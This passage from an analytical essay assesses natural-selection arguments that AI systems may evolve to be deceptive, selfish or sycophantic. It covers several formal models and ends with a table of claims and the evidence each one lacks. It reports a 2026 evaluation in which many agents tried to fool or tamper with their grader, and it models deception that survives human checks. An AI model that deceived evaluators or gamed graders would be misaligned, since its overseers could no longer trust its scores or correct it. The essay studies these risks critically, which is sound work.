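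Hendrycks's appendix also contains a stricter version of Lewontin's conditions, taken from Godfrey-Smith. It requires a trait to be correlated with how much information individuals pass on, partly because of what the trait does. Alder, the model that succeeded because of a coin toss, would not meet this condition. The stricter version avoids circularity, but it has to be checked separately for each trait. Evidence that AI systems vary and spread at different rates does not show that deception helps them spread. Selection might favour deception, work against it or have no effect on it, so the danger depends on the direction of selection as well as its strength.

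Boudry and Friederich also say the argument about hidden deception is nearly circular. They argue that an AI would hide selfish aims from its breeders only if it already had them, so selection cannot have made it selfish. This objection seems too strong. Selection never explains where the first variant came from. Tutt's explanation of the moths took the first dark moth for granted, and nobody thinks that made it circular. Hendrycks needs only a few deceptive systems to begin with, which then survive inspection more often than the others. But he does need evidence that such systems arise and that developers fail to notice as they become more common. Boudry and Friederich say they know of no compelling reason to expect this.

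Like their opponents, Boudry and Friederich expect that AI systems would become selfish if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for many generations. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry calls Darwinian selection a "proven mechanism" for producing selfish and aggressive creatures, in computers as much as in living things. The two sides still disagree, mostly about how likely AI systems are to escape human selection, which is an empirical question.

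### Cowen's request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen could not see why Hendrycks found his own paper so persuasive. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), Cowen pointed out that evolutionary biology and economics have many formal models and asked why Hendrycks, who put the probability of doom above 80%, had not built one. Cowen wanted any such model to assume that people will, at least at first, reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, and that people can use *principal-agent contracts*, which reward an agent for its results when its employer cannot watch everything it does.

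The request was fair, because anyone who writes a formal model has to state what fitness is and what affects it. But the model's conclusions are only as reliable as its assumptions, and both of Cowen's assumptions need evidence. An AI may please people by being useful or by flattering them. Contracts work on agents that respond to rewards, and Cowen asked whether AIs would be averse to risk, since risk aversion affects how hard an agent works under such a contract.

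Six months later, Cowen posted the abstract of a model in Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, describe an economy in which profit-maximising firms use AI to automate production, including the production of more AI. Machines that distort production in favour of machines can displace those that serve consumers efficiently. Ely and Szentes find that if the AI systems are not perfectly transparent, the distorting machines destabilise every efficient arrangement, and the only stable competitive outcome reduces consumption to catastrophic levels.

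This is a theorem about an imaginary economy, and its most important assumption is about transparency. No real system is perfectly transparent, but a small lack of transparency may do less harm in a real economy, where firms can also change suppliers, hire auditors and sue. Firms could help test this by planting self-promoting behaviour in test systems and measuring how often their ordinary checks detect it.

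Cowen later made empirical claims in Marginal Revolution's *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* (2026). He says that consumers' choices push AI models towards usefulness and sycophancy, and that both are already visible in the data. He thinks armies value obedience to an extreme degree, so military models will evolve to be obedient. He considers these pressures relatively benign, though he adds that bad or badly mistaken people may give the orders. These claims specify traits and buyers, so they could be false. For example, military models might refuse as many orders as consumer models, perhaps because officers want to avoid illegal acts.

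### Harris's model of self-designing AI

Harris starts from the Price equation and then models AI programs that design their own successors. Each program proposes new programs, with fixed probabilities that depend on its own code. People cannot control what it proposes, but they decide how much computing power to give its descendants, and Harris defines the program's fitness as that amount. "Fitter programs get more computing power" is therefore true by definition in this model, but the definition does not explain why people give one program more than another.

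A program's immediate fitness doesn't determine how well its line will do. Suppose that program J has a fitness of 3 but designs poor successors, so all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program K has a fitness of only 1, but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. Starting with one unit of each, the lines grow as follows:

| Generations later | Size of J's line | Size of K's line |
|---|---|---|
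| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 3 | 512 |

Harris measures long-run success by the *lineage exponent*:

$$g_n=\lim_{s\to\infty} Z_n(s)^{1/s}$$

Here $Z_n(s)$ is the size of program $n$'s line after $s$ generations. The exponent is the line's long-run average growth factor per generation, which is 1 for J and 2 for K. For a line with many branches, it is the geometric mean, across generations, of the arithmetic mean of fitness within each generation. Like Pence and Ramsey's formula, it measures growth over an infinite future, so nobody can observe it directly.

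Harris proves that survival of the fittest need not make average fitness rise. Suppose each program designs exactly one successor, and people give each successor half the computing power that its parent got. Fitness then falls towards zero. Selection cannot prevent this, because each generation contains only one kind of program. In the Price equation, the covariance is zero and the whole fall comes from changes between parents and offspring. "Selection raises fitness" is therefore not true by definition, and it cannot be proved without further assumptions.

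Harris then adds assumptions that make it true: fitness has an upper limit, and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself. A locked copy produces only further copies with the same fitness, so a run of bad designs cannot wipe out an earlier success. Under these conditions, average fitness approaches the highest value that any line of programs can reach. A fixed chance of producing an equally fit successor is not enough, because average fitness can then rise and fall forever.

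Whether these conditions hold in practice is an empirical question. Keeping an old program in storage would not satisfy them, because they require a locked copy to keep receiving computing power. Today's developers often withdraw old models, as OpenAI did when it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. A developer of self-designing systems could permanently reserve computing power for old versions, but the theory of selection does not guarantee that it would.

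Even maximum fitness may not be good for people. Harris shows that if one bad program could do unlimited harm, a population of programs could be close to maximum fitness and still lead to catastrophe.

The convergence theorem also shows why selection favours deception in Harris's model if deceiving human evaluators adds to fitness. Suppose capability can add up to 10 to a program's fitness, and skill at deception up to 5. If some programs can reach both limits, the highest fitness is 15. The average can approach 15 only if nearly all the programs are both highly capable and highly deceptive.

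Suppose that evaluators catch many deceptions and punish them, so that each point of deception gains one point of fitness but loses two on average. Fitness is then capability minus deception, and its highest value is 10. The average can approach 10 only if nearly all the programs are highly capable and almost entirely honest. The same convergence theorem applies in both cases, but selection favours deception in the first and honesty in the second because only the first assumes that deception adds to fitness on balance.

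*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a 2026 capability evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. These attempts don't show that deception gives agents an advantage. To test Harris's assumption, researchers would need to compare equally able agents and check whether those that tampered received more computing power or became the basis for more successors.

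Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, rather than by human judgement. This would help if the scoring were hard to fool. The evaluation at OpenAI suggests that agents may attack automatic graders too, so an objective test still needs checking.

### What the other 2026 models count as fitness

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) defines fitness as a score on a test of alignment, meaning how far a model behaves as its evaluators think it should. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has a signal, which affects the test score, and a true value, which represents its effect on the world. The paper calls a belief deceptive if its signal is positive and its true value is negative. Models with higher scores are more likely to be copied into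 the next generation.

The results depend mainly on the correlation between signal and value, which Eicher sets in advance. In the simplest version, a quarter of the beliefs should be deceptive at the start if signal and value are unrelated. After selection, 35% were deceptive, compared with 0% when the correlation was perfect. Stronger selection sped up the process but hardly changed the final share of deceptive beliefs, which was between 19% and 21%.

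In another version, Eicher drew beliefs from benign, neutral and deceptive groups. When only 10% of the beliefs came from the deceptive group, 32% of the surviving beliefs were deceptive, which Eicher finds troubling. The two percentages are not quite comparable, because the 32% counts any belief with a positive signal and a negative value. That can include beliefs from the neutral group, whose average value was only slightly above zero. Eicher also assumed that the benign and deceptive groups had the same average signal, so the test could not distinguish them.

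Like a theorem, the simulation therefore shows what follows if tests are a poor guide to value. Researchers could find out how poor real tests are by comparing models' alignment scores before release with the harm that independent investigators record afterwards.

In their paper on coevolution, Lo and Zhao define fitness as the long-run growth of a *lineage*, a group of AI systems that may share weights and computers. An aligned system uses some of its resources to help people, while a self-directed one uses everything to copy itself. Helping people may still increase a lineage's long-run growth, because systems that share weights or computers can all fail at once, and people may choose which ones to restore.

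Suppose that normal periods and failures alternate. In a normal period, self-directed systems multiply by 4, while aligned ones only replace themselves. After a failure, people restore every aligned system and no self-directed ones. If a lineage keeps the same mixture throughout, it grows as follows:

| Share of aligned systems | Growth in a normal period | Growth in a failure | Growth over both |
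|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Two thirds | 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| All | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A lineage in which two thirds of the systems are aligned does best. But if people restored a random half of all systems, a fully self-directed lineage would double over the two periods and a fully aligned one would halve. Selection would then favour no alignment. Lo and Zhao prove general results of this kind. In their model, selection favours alignment only if people direct their help accurately enough and AI systems cannot easily restore themselves. Even then, selection may not favour enough alignment for humans to survive.

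They also find that people may stop directing their help carefully. Checking how AI systems behave takes effort, while everyone shares the benefits, so each person has a reason to leave it to others. Harsh penalties can backfire by making AI systems benefit more from appearing aligned than from being aligned. Records of real outages could help test the main assumption. If companies restore the most profitable systems first, regardless of how those systems have treated people, the advantage of alignment would mostly disappear.

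*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses the same measure of fitness to compare how fast AI systems adapt through selection, through inherited learning and through their own search for improvements. In its basic model, one of two actions succeeds in each generation. If the first succeeds 70% of the time, a lineage grows fastest when 70% of its members choose it. If an evaluator wrongly aims for an even split, more searching only gets the lineage to that split sooner. Its growth factor is then about 8% below the best possible in each generation, and after ten generations at that split it will typically be 44% as big as it would have been with the 70% split.

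That result is a theorem too. How often real evaluators aim at the wrong target is an empirical question, which developers could investigate by having independent testers score each new version. If the scores from a system's own evaluator rose steadily while the independent scores stayed flat or fell, the target would probably be wrong.

### Eight claims and their status

| Claim | Status | Missing evidence |
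|---|---|---|
| Fitter AIs spread further, where fitness is the degree of spread (Hendrycks) | Definitional | None could count for or against it |
| Selection favours selfish AIs, where selfish behaviour is whatever increases an AI's own spread (Hendrycks) | Close to definitional | A test for selfishness that does not refer to spread |
| Deceptive AIs are fitter in competitive markets (Hendrycks) | Empirical | Whether buyers keep deceptive systems longer than honest ones that work equally well |
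| AIs that copy themselves without supervision will become selfish (Boudry and Friederich) | Empirical | Which traits spread in enclosed experiments, and how likely AIs are to escape human selection |
| Consumers select for sycophancy and armies for obedience (Marginal Revolution) | Empirical | Comparisons of similar models developed for each kind of buyer |
| Average fitness approaches its highest reachable value (Harris) | Theorem, if fitness is limited and locked copies persist | Whether developers keep giving old versions computing power |
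| Selection favours both capability and deception (Harris) | Theorem, if deception adds to fitness | Whether deceptive systems receive more computing power than equally capable honest ones |
| Selection can favour AIs that help people (Lo and Zhao) | Theorem, if people reward helpful AIs accurately and AIs depend on them | Which systems people restore after failures, and how well AIs can restore themselves |
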